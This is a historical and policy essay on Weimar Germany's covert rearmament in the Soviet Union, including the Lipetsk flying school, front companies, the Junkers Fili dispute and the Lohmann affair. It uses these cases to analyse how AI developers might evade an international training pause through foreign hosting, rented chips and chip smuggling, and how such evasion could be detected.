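Before officers left for the Soviet Union, the army discharged them and removed their names from its published list of officers. They had to consent to this, because the risk was considerable. The army promised to take them back afterwards, but they had no legal claim to their old posts, and if the secret came out in the meantime, the government would have had strong reason to disown them. They could not tell anyone why they had left, not even their closest relatives, and the ministry gave each of them a cover story.

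The officers travelled on genuine passports with valid transit visas, but with false names and occupations. The ministry chose a different outfit for each traveller, because a dozen fit young men in identical new suits would have looked like a military unit.

Small groups of Germans took the Nord Express, the luxury train from Paris to Riga. At Dünaburg in Latvia (now Daugavpils), staff from Intourist, the Soviet travel agency, discreetly took charge of them. Soviet border guards knew who was coming and treated them more courteously than ordinary travellers. In Moscow, Zentrale Moskau looked after them and sent them on to Lipetsk, where they wore civilian clothes or Soviet uniforms without badges of rank.

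The course lasted from about May to September. Trainees first got used to the Fokker, which was faster and more powerful than anything they had flown at home. They then learned to fly in small formations and finally in a squadron of nine. They practised shooting, at first with a camera in place of a machine gun, and ended with mock battles between two squadrons. Junge counts only three fatal accidents in all the years at Lipetsk.

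Some trainees went home by the same train. Others took a Soviet ship from Leningrad, which bypassed Latvia and Lithuania but ended at a German port with customs. To avoid customs, some slipped ashore at night along the Kiel Canal. The army then reinstated the returning officers.

Most of these precautions were meant to hide the programme from other Germans. Allied inspectors left early in 1927, but a customs clerk or a pacifist journalist could still have exposed it. The switch to school-leavers in 1928 probably also helped secrecy, since they had not yet joined the army and their absence left no gap in its lists.

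### A shipment of fighters

In September 1923 three former German officers visited the Dutch aircraft maker Anthony Fokker. Junge relates that they ordered 50 D.XI fighters, an existing type, and 50 of the new D.XIII, and told him the aircraft were for a company in Argentina. The aircraft were actually for the German army, which wanted them in case the French occupation of the Ruhr led to war. The money came from a fund for resistance there.

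The German government called off the resistance that same month, leaving the army with 100 fighters that it could not legally own. The army sold the older type to Romania through Fokker for more than 1.4 million guilders, which went towards Lipetsk. The 50 D.XIIIs were to go to the school. Speidel remembers about 100 Fokkers being bought for Lipetsk, but he is evidently counting the whole order.

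Workers packed the D.XIIIs in crates up to 12 metres long. On 28 May 1925, by Junge's account, the steamer *Edmund Hugo Stinnes 4* left the Baltic port of Stettin with the crates and several officers of the Truppenamt on board. Another account puts the sailing a month later. At Leningrad the Soviet air force loaded the crates onto a train and took them to Lipetsk. Stahr arrived with the first five members of staff just over a week after the crates, and the team began assembling the aircraft.

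Most later equipment took the same sea route, except when ice closed the Gulf of Finland. The army could not send equipment through Poland. The railway through Lithuania and Latvia involved six border and customs checks, so the army used it only for goods that could pass as ordinary trade. Pilots flew the prototypes over the Baltic states at high altitude without landing.

Bombs and ammunition were too dangerous and too obvious to ship through Stettin, so army officers sailed them across the Baltic in small boats, some of which sank with everything on board. When pilots died at Lipetsk, their coffins came back in crates labelled "machine parts", and a few customs officers who knew the secret helped get the crates out of the port.

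The Fokkers had British Napier engines. When these needed major repairs, Speidel writes, the German army shipped them from Russia to the manufacturer in England and later collected them, even though Britain was one of the powers whose officers had been disarming Germany.

### What the two sides exchanged

The Soviet Union mainly gave the Germans space to train and test. Speidel describes almost complete freedom in the air, apart from small closed zones over factories. Outside those zones, the Soviets did not control where German aircraft flew or why.

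The Soviets got training and a close look at German technology. German foremen taught Soviet mechanics, who also serviced the school's aircraft. At the end of 1926 the deputy war commissar, Josef Unshlikht, reported to Stalin and the Politburo that 16 Soviet pilots, 45 mechanics and about 40 skilled workers had trained at Lipetsk. Soviet experts watched the German tests for whole seasons, and in 1931 Soviet pilots flew the new German aircraft.

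The Soviet Union benefited at least as much from the school at Kazan. A Red Army report that Johnson cites in War on the Rocks credited the school with the redesign of most Soviet armoured vehicles.

Germany also opened its own staff courses to Soviet officers, which the treaty did not forbid. Between 25 and 45 officers visited each year from 1926 to 1933, according to HistoryNet, and 17 took the general staff course, the army's most advanced training. Captain Martin Fiebig and a small team also taught future commanders of the Soviet air force in Russia from 1926 to 1928. In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, Johnson says Germans helped train thousands of Soviet officers. At most a few hundred of them visited Germany, so the great majority must have learned from Germans in the Soviet Union.

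Speidel thought the exchange of ideas was very one-sided. He writes that the German army handed over its manuals, tactical studies and even its secret plans for expansion, and got almost nothing back. The Soviet air force held one large display of its equipment, near Moscow, and he judged most of it obsolete.

Speidel's judgement deserves less weight because he was writing in the early Cold War and fills several pages with generalisations about the Russian character. Johnson finds that the Germans adopted the ideas of paratroops and dive-bombing from the Soviet air force. Even Speidel calls the Soviet artillery excellent and says working with it taught his observers a great deal.

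### Friction and surveillance

Neither side was as open as it had promised to be. The Germans wanted mock combat against Soviet fighter squadrons. Soviet officers agreed, then postponed it and finally cancelled it. Junge describes regular contests between nine German and nine Soviet aircraft, but Speidel, who was in Russia, remembers only one limited joint air exercise.

During manoeuvres, German observers circled over the agreed place at the agreed time and found no Soviet troops, or radioed Soviet batteries and got no answer. The Soviet officers always apologised politely. Speidel suspected they were more afraid of showing their own weaknesses than of spies.

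The Germans held back some of their most sensitive equipment. Junge mentions a device for sending photographs by radio from an aircraft to the ground, which they never took to Lipetsk. This contradicts Speidel's claim that Germany shared everything. Soviet agents stole German blueprints when they were dissatisfied with what they had received. Junge also reports that goods arrived at the base with what looked like deliberate damage.

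The worst quarrel came when Germany started to need the base less. After 1930 the army moved observer training to Braunschweig in northern Germany. Soviet officers, who had shown little interest in the observers until then, asked for them back and also wanted the Germans to train whole units of night bombers in Russia. Speidel thinks they believed Germany was hiding such bombers, but it was not. The army refused both requests but offered to do more testing at Lipetsk, which the Soviet air force had wanted most for some time.

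The Soviets could watch the Germans closely. A Soviet liaison officer controlled all of the school's contact with the outside world except the German courier to Moscow. The Soviet secret police kept reports on Stahr. The mechanics who serviced the aircraft could have shut down the school on any day. No Allied inspector in Germany ever had this kind of access. Speidel never learned what his hosts thought of what they saw, because they took care not to show surprise, approval or doubt.

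### Who in Berlin knew

In 1922 Seeckt wanted the German government to have no part in the dealings with Moscow and no official knowledge of them. Chancellor Wirth knew of them unofficially and had already given Seeckt money for them.

In July, Count Brockdorff-Rantzau, soon to be ambassador in Moscow, sent the president and Chancellor Wirth a memorandum opposing even the appearance of a military tie to Russia. Wirth passed it to Seeckt, who replied that anyone who thought Rapallo a mistake was unfit for the post. Brockdorff-Rantzau got the post anyway and seems to have come round to Seeckt's view.

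Johnson describes the German government as "largely ignorant" of the army's work in Russia at the time of the December 1926 scandal. But the editor of Speidel's article has no doubt that the chancellors, defence ministers and foreign ministers of the decade knew about the military side of the policy.

The evidence that politicians knew is better for some than for others. Speidel himself briefed Wilhelm Groener, defence minister from 1928, on the flying in Russia. The editor relies on an American historian for Gustav Stresemann, foreign minister from 1923 to 1929. The historian had read the German files and found that Stresemann knew of the rearmament there. The editor's evidence for several others comes from interviews with former generals, who had an obvious interest after 1945 in showing that politicians had approved.

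The arrangement also depended on officials outside the army knowing about it. The Foreign Office's diplomatic couriers carried the bases' mail. Those who knew about the blue budget included the finance minister Hermann Dietrich, two senior civil servants, an official of the national audit office and two members of parliament. One of the two members was a Social Democrat, although a Social Democrat had denounced the army's Russian dealings in the Reichstag in 1926. Dietrich became finance minister only in 1930, so the list partly reflects the programme's last years.

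Both views can be largely right. Most ministers and nearly all members of parliament probably knew nothing, while the few whose help or silence the army needed knew about the bases in general terms. Because the ministers who knew could have stopped the funding but let it continue, it is hard to treat the bases as the private venture of a disobedient general.

### Why the bases closed

By the early 1930s the Reichswehr had less need for bases in the Soviet Union. The Allied inspectors had left Germany, observer training had already moved there, and in December 1932 the other powers at the Geneva disarmament conference recognised Germany's claim to equal rights in armaments. According to HistoryNet, army leaders decided in 1932 to close the bases the following year because training and testing would cost far less in Germany.

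Speidel instead recalls that the army still wanted to keep the bases in 1933, because nobody yet knew how fast Germany could rearm openly, and that Hitler ordered the break that summer. Herbert von Dirksen, the German ambassador in Moscow, believed that the Soviet side had ended the cooperation. Speidel's account is the most convincing on the final order, because the ministry sent him to Lipetsk to carry it out. But the army had been losing its reasons to stay for some years, and a different German government might well have closed the bases a little later.

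Kama closed in 1933 too. Junge says Tomka closed in 1931, while Speidel and Johnson say all the bases operated until 1933. Perhaps the tests stopped in 1931 and the formal arrangement lasted longer. Johnson reports that the trials persuaded German commanders that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning, which would help explain why the tests ended early.

The Soviet side had nearly all the leverage at Lipetsk. The Germans nominally owned everything they had brought or built there, but they could keep only what they could take away, and they needed Soviet trains to move it. The mood was tense, and somebody had shot at the German commander in the night. The talks stalled over the newest prototypes, which both sides wanted, until Speidel went to Moscow under secret police guard and settled the matter with a Soviet air force general.

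The Germans took the prototypes and everything else they could move. The Soviet air force got the airfield with its hangars, workshops and hospital, and the remaining Fokkers, which were too worn out to fly home. Speidel remembers this happening in the autumn, but Junge dates the handover to 18 August 1933 and the final departure to 15 September.

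## Front companies and foreign subsidiaries

Before the German army had its own bases in the Soviet Union, it tried to get German companies to make weapons there, but this went badly. By the end of 1926, the poison gas plant had failed, the Soviet government was buying the aircraft factory, and the factory's former operator had sent politicians in Berlin his account of the affair.

Not all of the companies involved were front companies. A front company looks commercial but exists to hide who pays for, owns or directs an activity, so without the secret there would be no company. A real firm with a secret contract has its own business and hides one customer. A foreign subsidiary belongs to a parent company at home, often openly, though it may hide what it makes or for whom. A firm registered abroad may also take a secret subsidy from another country's government. Weimar Germany had all four:

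| Kind | Example | Owner | Secret money | Product | Cover story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front company | GEFU, Berlin and Moscow | The army | Army funds | None of its own; it financed arms plants | Promoting trade |
| Real firm with a secret contract | Stoltzenberg, Hamburg | Hugo Stoltzenberg | Army funds | Poison gas, made near Samara | Fertiliser |
| Foreign subsidiary | Junkers works at Fili, near Moscow | Hugo Junkers | Army funds, partly through GEFU | Military aircraft | A private business concession |
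| Foreign firm with a secret subsidy | IvS, The Hague | Three German shipyards | Navy funds | Submarine designs | A Dutch engineering office |

The labels "front company" and "foreign subsidiary" overlap. The works at Fili also had a secret army contract, and IvS was Dutch only by registration. The factory that Junkers opened at Limhamn in Sweden in 1925 was a simpler subsidiary. According to the Deutsches Museum in Munich, which keeps the firm's papers, the factory built large multi-engined aircraft that Germany could not build at home until 1926.

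### GEFU, the army's trading company

GEFU (Gesellschaft zur Förderung gewerblicher Unternehmungen, roughly "Society for the Promotion of Commercial Enterprises") passed money from Sondergruppe R, the German army's Russian office, to German firms in the Soviet Union. Anyone who checked those firms' accounts would have found a trading company and no link to the army, the embassy or the government. *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany* (Byers, 2002), a dissertation on Hugo Junkers, dates GEFU to the summer of 1922, when the German and Soviet armies concluded their secret agreement.

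GEFU had one fairly successful line of business, which was arranging for factories in Zlatoust, Tula and Leningrad to make grenades and shells for both armies. At the end of 1926, publicity forced the two sides to cut production sharply. This account comes from Sunderland's *Russo-German Military Collaboration, 1922-1933*, a 1960 student essay that relies on the first historians of the subject.

GEFU failed in 1925 after speculating with money abroad. The army replaced it with a similar company, Wirtschaftskontor ("Economic Office"), or WIKO. Its head in Moscow was Major Tschunke, one of the officers who had negotiated with the Soviets in 1921. WIKO soon had little left to finance. In January 1927, Sunderland writes, the army told the Foreign Office that the gas plant, the ammunition factories and the Junkers works had all stopped. It also described its flying school at Lipetsk as a private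 enterprise with German funding, the same cover story GEFU had used.

Front companies could hide people as well as money. According to Johnson, the German chemists who went to test gas near Moscow in 1926 travelled as employees of GELA, the "Society for Agricultural Products".

### Junkers at Fili

Hugo Junkers, who had built the first all-metal passenger aircraft, the F-13, did not want to work for the army. In May 1920 he listed in his diary the reasons to avoid state help, among them the "extremely irritating" conditions attached. The Allies then left him little choice. In October 1920 their inspectors seized eleven F-13s packed in Hamburg for export to the United States. Under a ban on building aircraft, his aircraft workforce halved within six months, and the factory turned to making cutlery and ice skates. The inspectors' success in Germany thus helped drive the firm to Russia, where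 Junkers also hoped to run an airline from Sweden to Persia.

Army officers came to Hugo Junkers's headquarters in Dessau in November 1921. They wanted a quick agreement and avoided his questions about money. They said the army would guarantee his capital or provide it "in some form" if the Soviets would not cover the costs. No company lawyer attended, because the plan was secret, and Junkers came away without a written commitment.

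Letters about the project used "Rumania" as a code name for Russia. *Germany and Soviet*, an October 1928 press report on Papers Past, gives more of the code from documents that a Berlin newspaper had just published. Junkers was "the firm N.N." and aeroplanes were "cases".

The army and Junkers never agreed on the cost. The army set aside 150 million paper marks for a first stage, a modest factory and repair works. Junkers' managers told Trotsky that they would need 350 million more. Because Niedermayer, the army's negotiator, signed the preliminary agreement with Moscow on 6 February 1922, Junkers assumed that the army accepted the company's estimate. But Niedermayer had repeated the army's lower figure in an annex that Junkers did not see.

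The secret contract between Junkers and the army followed on 15 March. In it, the army promised 100 million marks as working capital, besides the 40 million to cover losses. The firm's papers, which Byers used, show that this March contract was with the army and that the final one with the Soviet government came only on 26 November. Hale instead writes that Junkers signed his first contracts with the Soviet government in March.

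By then the money had lost much of its value to inflation. The army's first payment, 40 million marks in March, was worth about $118,000. In July, 35 million marks was worth only $66,000.

The Soviet contract let Junkers build aircraft for 30 years. He had to build a factory able to produce 300 aircraft and 450 engines a year by March 1924, and lay a railway line to it. The Soviet government promised to buy only a fifth of the output. It ordered 100 two-seaters in December 1922. A month later French troops occupied the Ruhr and cut Junkers off from his only source of duralumin, the light alloy he built with. By December 1924 he had delivered 73 aircraft, none of which reached the agreed performance. Sunderland writes that the Soviet government never ordered any aircraft, but the detailed records in Byers leave little doubt that it did.

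The army was also a poor customer. When it bought the Fokker fighters in 1923, Junkers was so angry that he threatened to tell the press about Fili. General Hasse of the Truppenamt called the purchase a misunderstanding and ordered 100 aircraft from Fili. GEFU added an interest-free loan of $500,000, which it doubled in February 1924. But the army soon halved the order, then cancelled the rest after Junkers refused to let the engine maker BMW into the factory.

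In April 1924 Junkers's negotiator, Gotthard Sachsenberg, bypassed the army and went to the Foreign Office. Under pressure from the ministry, the army turned the 4 million gold marks it had already paid into a subsidy and added 4 million more. Junkers was to borrow another 12 million, but credit was scarce and the banks would not lend for a foreign venture that he was not free to explain. When his managers told possible lenders about it, Seeckt accused the managers of betraying the secret. That November Seeckt refused arbitration on "military and political grounds".

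Junkers was partly at fault himself. His chief accountant revealed in 1934 that the firm had kept two sets of books and recorded money that went to Dessau as spending at Fili. In 1924 Sachsenberg had shown an army officer the accounts and reported $1.5 million of spending at Fili, but that figure is now hard to trust. Junkers was also losing a lot of money on airlines across Europe. His aircraft company ran out of money in October 1925, and the state took control of it.

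The dispute went to arbitration after all, under Walter Simons, the president of Germany's highest court. Both sides now had to put in writing what they had previously kept off paper. The army ministry's first submission, Deutsches Museum's *Schreiben des RWM an den Reichsgerichtspräsidenten Walter Simons mit 1. Schriftsatz* (1926), runs to 223 sheets with 35 annexes. Junkers' second brief, Deutsches Museum's *Zweiter Schriftsatz von Seiten des Prof. Junkers in der Streitsache* (1926), claimed damages from the state. Simons ruled for Junkers in March 1926 and wrote to the foreign minister that both the army and the Soviet government had raised hopes they could never have met. The army rejected the ruling, calling Simons biased because his son-in-law had once worked for Junkers, and the cabinet backed the army.

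On 1 May Junkers sent more than 100 copies of his own account to ministers and senior officials. A second version went to opposition politicians and members of the parliamentary budget committee. Hale and Johnson place this leak in December 1926, but the firm's copy of the second version is dated 25 June. Junkers knew that publicity put pressure on the state. At a meeting in September, he and his managers listed their means of pressure, including the army ministry's fear of public discussion of GEFU.

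The *Manchester Guardian* published the story in December, and the government settled with Junkers within three weeks. He got his company back for 1 million marks and some aircraft and equipment, and the state wrote off more than 26 million marks of the company's debts. In return, he gave up all his claims over Russia. The Soviet government bought the Fili works for 6 million marks. Byers regards the works as the foundation of the Soviet aircraft industry, and by 1941 they employed more than 12,000 people.

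### The Stoltzenberg gas plant

The gas project had much in common with Fili, but there is less evidence about it. Feldgrau's *German Military in the Soviet Union 1918-1933*, an amateur history without references, dates Bersol, the joint German-Soviet company behind the project, to the late summer of 1923 and names GEFU as the German partner. The army relied on Hugo Stoltzenberg, a chemical manufacturer from Hamburg, for the plant near Samara.

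The Soviets expected half a million gas shells a year. According to Vandenbroeck's online history, which seems to follow Johnson's research closely, by 1925 the plant was making superphosphate, a fertiliser, and small amounts of phosgene, a gas that attacks the lungs. The Soviets sent Vladimir Ipatieff, who had once run their chemical weapons programme, to inspect it. He found it unsafe and unfit for mass production. The German army investigated separately and concluded that Stoltzenberg had been lying about the plant. The failure, which Sunderland blames on faulty processes, left Stoltzenberg's Hamburg company struggling to survive.

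### IvS, the submarine office in The Hague

The navy did better in the Netherlands. Three German shipyards ran Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw ("Engineering Office for Shipbuilding"), or IvS, with secret naval subsidies. *The Lohmann Affair*, an anonymous article in the CIA's journal based partly on captured German files, calls IvS highly successful. IvS did real engineering work, but it kept in touch with naval headquarters through a front company, Mentor Bilanz, whose name suggests a firm of accountants.

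In 1926 the navy arranged for a yard in Cádiz, Spain, to build a medium-sized submarine to an IvS design. The work trained German technicians and gave the navy a prototype. Its torpedo tubes fired without releasing the large air bubble that normally gave away a submarine's position.

The same year, Feldgrau reports, the Soviets offered to build German-designed submarines. The German navy declined, partly because it thought its arrangements in the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland were better. IvS was still designing submarines in the 1930s.

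### From the secret budget to the foreign site

The army's money for Russia passed through several intermediaries. One source was the Ruhr fund, which Chancellor Wilhelm Cuno had set up in secret and which had paid for the Fokkers. Byers reports that 70 million gold marks from the fund went to GEFU. GEFU then lent money to firms in Germany or advanced it on orders, and the firms bought materials and shipped them east. For a time Junkers built the aircraft in Dessau and only reassembled them at Fili. Much of the money for a factory near Moscow therefore never had to leave Germany. To a bank clerk, the payments would have looked like ordinary loans from a trading company to a manufacturer.

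The army's "black funds" were hidden from most of the German government, but Cuno had authorised this one himself. War on the Rocks describes the funds simply as hidden from the government.

The navy had a better source of money in the warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered it to scrap in 1919 and 1920. It kept the proceeds, at least $25 million according to the CIA article. A share of the Ruhr money and some smaller sums brought its secret fund to nearly $30 million. Captain Walter Lohmann, the head of the Naval Transport Division, paid most of it to shipyards, aircraft makers and others through a Berlin bank, the Berliner Bankverein. In 1925 he used the fund to buy a controlling interest in the bank.

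### The Lohmann affair

Lohmann was a supply officer, and his superiors trusted him completely. He had picked the fund's only auditor, who had no authority to question whether a payment was wise. The weak oversight did little harm at first. Besides IvS, Lohmann paid for aircraft prototypes and for a flying service that trained a dozen young naval officers a year.

By about 1926 the money was running low, and Lohmann went into business to replenish it. He backed a company that planned to raise sunken ships by encasing them in ice, and another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. His Berliner Bacon Company tried to take the British bacon market from the Danes, and he thought its fast refrigerator ships would also make good troop transports in a war. The bacon company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

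Lohmann's largest failure was Phoebus, a film company. He wanted it to make patriotic films and hoped to use its foreign offices for spying. From 1924 to 1927 he gave it more than $2.5 million, two and a half times what GEFU lent Junkers. He told his superiors about only one of the five grants, a government-guaranteed loan, and got their signatures by pretending that another company would cover any loss. He guaranteed two later loans by signing for the state himself.

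In the summer of 1927 a former Phoebus director named Isenburg, who had resigned in disgust the year before, told all this to Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*. Wenkel had already begun to wonder who was keeping the company in business. He checked the story and published it on 8 and 9 August.

The journalist thought the Lohmann affair was a scandal about naval money for right-wing propaganda and did not see the rearmament behind it. The cabinet kept him from getting any further by suspending Lohmann, putting pressure on the newspaper and asking party leaders to keep quiet. Lohmann was not court-martialled, since a trial might have revealed the treaty violations. The defence minister and the head of the navy resigned. In parliament a young Communist, Ernst Schneller, correctly said that Lohmann had helped build submarines in Spain. But he added that Germany's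 former enemies were helping in order to prepare an attack on the Soviet Union, and hardly anyone took him seriously.

The scandal left the secret programme better run. A new commission, which included the finance minister and the president of the national audit office, had to approve all secret military projects. That may explain why the finance ministry and the audit office both knew of the army's blue budget. The navy's secret spending then roughly tripled, from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. A Nuremberg trial document outlining the navy's secret work lists the closing of indefensible projects and the "resumption and carrying on of other work" among the scandal's effects (PHDN, 1945).

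### Did business trouble expose the secret?

Business trouble was common. Johnson blames the failures in Russia mostly on the chaos and poverty that followed the civil war, and German inflation made them worse. But secrecy also left the people involved easy to cheat and likely to run out of money, because they could not use banks, courts or auditors. Junkers could not explain to a bank what he wanted a loan for, the army could hardly sue Stoltzenberg in open court, and Lohmann's superiors had not let an independent auditor examine his accounts.

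Trouble at these companies does not seem to have always led to exposure. GEFU collapsed in 1925 and the army replaced it, but historians have recorded no public scandal over this. GEFU's name came out a year later, after the quarrel over Fili. Stoltzenberg's failure angered both governments, but that quarrel also seems to have stayed private at the time.

Fili fits the claim best, though the legal case itself revealed nothing to the public because the arbitration was confidential. The case mattered because it left Hugo Junkers with a favourable ruling that the government ignored, and with a strong reason to go to parliament. He had also spent years courting politicians and journalists with free flights, and had given some politicians money. His complaint had a hundred influential readers, which many people who lose money on a secret contract would not have.

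The Lohmann affair supports only half of the claim. Failed ventures and an aggrieved former director exposed the fund, but not the treaty violations it had paid for. The Bankverein's other shareholders were furious about their losses and could have revealed far more, but kept quiet. IvS is the clearest exception. It was good at its work and its owners had good reason to want it to continue, so nobody had a grievance to take to a newspaper.

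Neither Byers nor the CIA article credits Allied inspectors with any part in these disclosures. It would be a little unfair to fault the inspectors for this, because they could not enter the Soviet Union or the Netherlands and had left Germany before the Phoebus story broke. Until early 1927, however, they could visit Dessau, GEFU's Berlin office and the Bankverein, where much of the evidence was.

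People verifying a training pause could track lawsuits and insolvencies at little cost, including those involving shell companies that buy AI chips. This would mostly expose ventures that were badly run or had made enemies, and only in countries where a disappointed partner could safely go to a journalist or a member of parliament. Both of the big leaks came out in Berlin. The Soviet state had known about Fili from the start, but Moscow had no free press to publish a leak.

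## Training AI models in another country

The German army had to move aircraft, pilots and money across several borders to use its Soviet bases. A developer under a training pause might have far less to move, because it could rent chips in another country and run them from home. Many Chinese AI companies already use data centres abroad in this way, because US export controls keep them from buying the best chips.

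### Four hypothetical cases

An arrangement counts as foreign hosting only if the party bound by the limits directs the work. Suppose a developer's home country has joined a pause that caps training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and a second country has not joined.

The developer could build its own cluster in the second country and train a model above the ceiling there. This is clearly foreign hosting, and it closely matches Lipetsk, which the German army equipped and ran itself. The developer would depend on its host, as the army did, and might have to abandon its buildings when it left.

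A developer could instead rent computing capacity from a foreign provider while its staff stay at home and send instructions over the internet. This is also foreign hosting, because the developer still chooses the data, starts the run and receives the finished weights. The closest German parallel is the Kama tank school, where the Red Army supplied most of the tanks.

The Soviet government knew exactly who was at Kama, but a cloud provider may know little more than a customer's name and how many chips it has booked, and the provider's government may not know even that. For the purposes of a pause, a country with no rule against such training runs still works as a host state if its government has never heard of them, though it is a stretch to say that the government "lets" them happen.

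In the third case, the developer trains a model at home to just below the ceiling, with approval, and gives the weights to a foreign affiliate, which continues the training. Junkers did something similar when he built aircraft in Dessau and reassembled them at Fili. A run of 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at home and another of the same size abroad add up to almost twice the ceiling, though neither exceeds it. The ceiling would therefore have to apply to all the compute used to train a model, whoever supplied it.

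The affiliate's training run is foreign hosting if the parent company directs it, which means picking the data, paying for the chips and getting the improved model back. If the parent sold the weights outright and has no further say, it has exported a model. Such an export could damage a pause just as much, but stopping it would take a separate rule.

Finally, a dozen of the developer's researchers might resign and join a company in the second country. This is foreign hosting only if the old employer still directs or pays for their work. The closest parallel is the German chemists who joined the Soviet gas programme. The submarine office in The Hague would have looked much the same from outside, but it was foreign hosting because the German navy backed it.

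### What has to cross the border

| What | How it travels | Trace | Counterpart in the 1920s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Air or sea freight | Export licences, customs forms, the maker's sales records | Fokker fighters in crates |
| Model weights | Internet, or a single drive | Network logs at most | Blueprints |
| Training data | Internet, or a suitcase of drives | Network logs, perhaps a customs search | Manuals and tactical studies |
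| Staff | By air, or not at all | Visas and passenger lists, or a remote login | Officers with false names |
| Money | Bank transfer | Bank records and company accounts | GEFU's loans |

Chips are the hardest of these to hide. Nvidia sells most of its GB300 chips in cabinets of 72, and each cabinet weighs well over a tonne, so a cluster of 6,000 chips fills more than 80 cabinets. The crated Fokker aircraft sent to Lipetsk were similarly bulky.

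A model's weights are the easiest thing to bring home. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The German army had to bring home each pilot it trained, but a developer needs to bring home only one file and can copy it as often as it likes.

If the developer rents chips, they don't have to cross a border at the time, because the provider already has them. Only data, weights and money have to move. *The Wall Street Journal* described such a case in June 2025. That March, four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training a model their company planned to build on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The engineers had split up the drives to avoid attention at Malaysian customs, much as the Reichswehr ministry gave each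 of its travelling officers a different outfit.

### Chinese companies and rented chips

The best evidence that Chinese companies train large models in South-east Asia is a November 2025 *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centres there. Much of the other reporting is about renting data-centre capacity in general, which companies can also use to run finished models for users. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to run its models but also asked about training clusters.

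The British company Nscale has leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises another *Financial Times* report. Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. If each chip did only 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for the older H100, they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two days. The deal involves a Chinese customer, a British provider, American chips and an Indonesian site, so the rules of a pause would have to specify which of the four governments was responsible for a training run on those chips.

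Renting chips remotely was legal under US law until November 2026. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley attributes this to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. The bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that those controls did not cover selling computing capacity over the internet. If a chip stayed in Malaysia and a customer in Beijing used it remotely, nobody had exported it to China.

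The American government knew that Chinese companies were getting around its rules by legally renting Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that officials were mapping these rentals by August 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to them. In November a scandal at Nvidia made tighter rules look likely, and Chinese companies hurried to rent capacity abroad (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026)).

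The legal position was less clear when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary bought the chips itself. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau stated that a sale to any company with an ultimate parent based in China needed a licence, wherever the buyer was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which such subsidiaries may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Trump administration officials disputed that the gap had existed.

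### Chips bought through intermediaries

Smuggling chips into China, by contrast, is a crime under US law. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never sold any real estate.

A month later the department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In a related case, prosecutors said workers had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, similar to the "machine parts" labels on German crates.

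These cases involve moving chips to the user, not hosting the user's training abroad. They are still relevant to a pause because a secret cluster in a host state would also need chips and could get them from the same kind of intermediary.

There is less evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia. Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports allegations that the company routed large quantities of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that verifiable evidence doesn't support the claims.

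Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, partly over possible false declarations about servers it had bought. The authorities also questioned its then chief executive, Alice Huang, but found too little evidence that she had committed a crime. Bloomberg has since reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). The report places restricted chips in China but does not prove that Megaspeed sent them.

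### American-backed clusters in the Gulf

The largest overseas clusters with American backing are legal and public. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is to build a one-gigawatt cluster there, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. That November the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each company may buy computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

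If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 35,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's ceiling in about eight hours. If the United States joined a pause and the Emirates did not, an American developer could train there without shipping anything, on machines that an Emirati firm had built and American firms were already running. The US government could make its chip licences conditional on obeying the pause, but it would have to do so before the chips arrived or find another way to enforce the pause.

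### US rules on chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security ended the general freedom to rent with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round export controls. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI in general.

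The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has two main parts. The first requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. A data centre that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

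The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the shipments appear in monthly reports.

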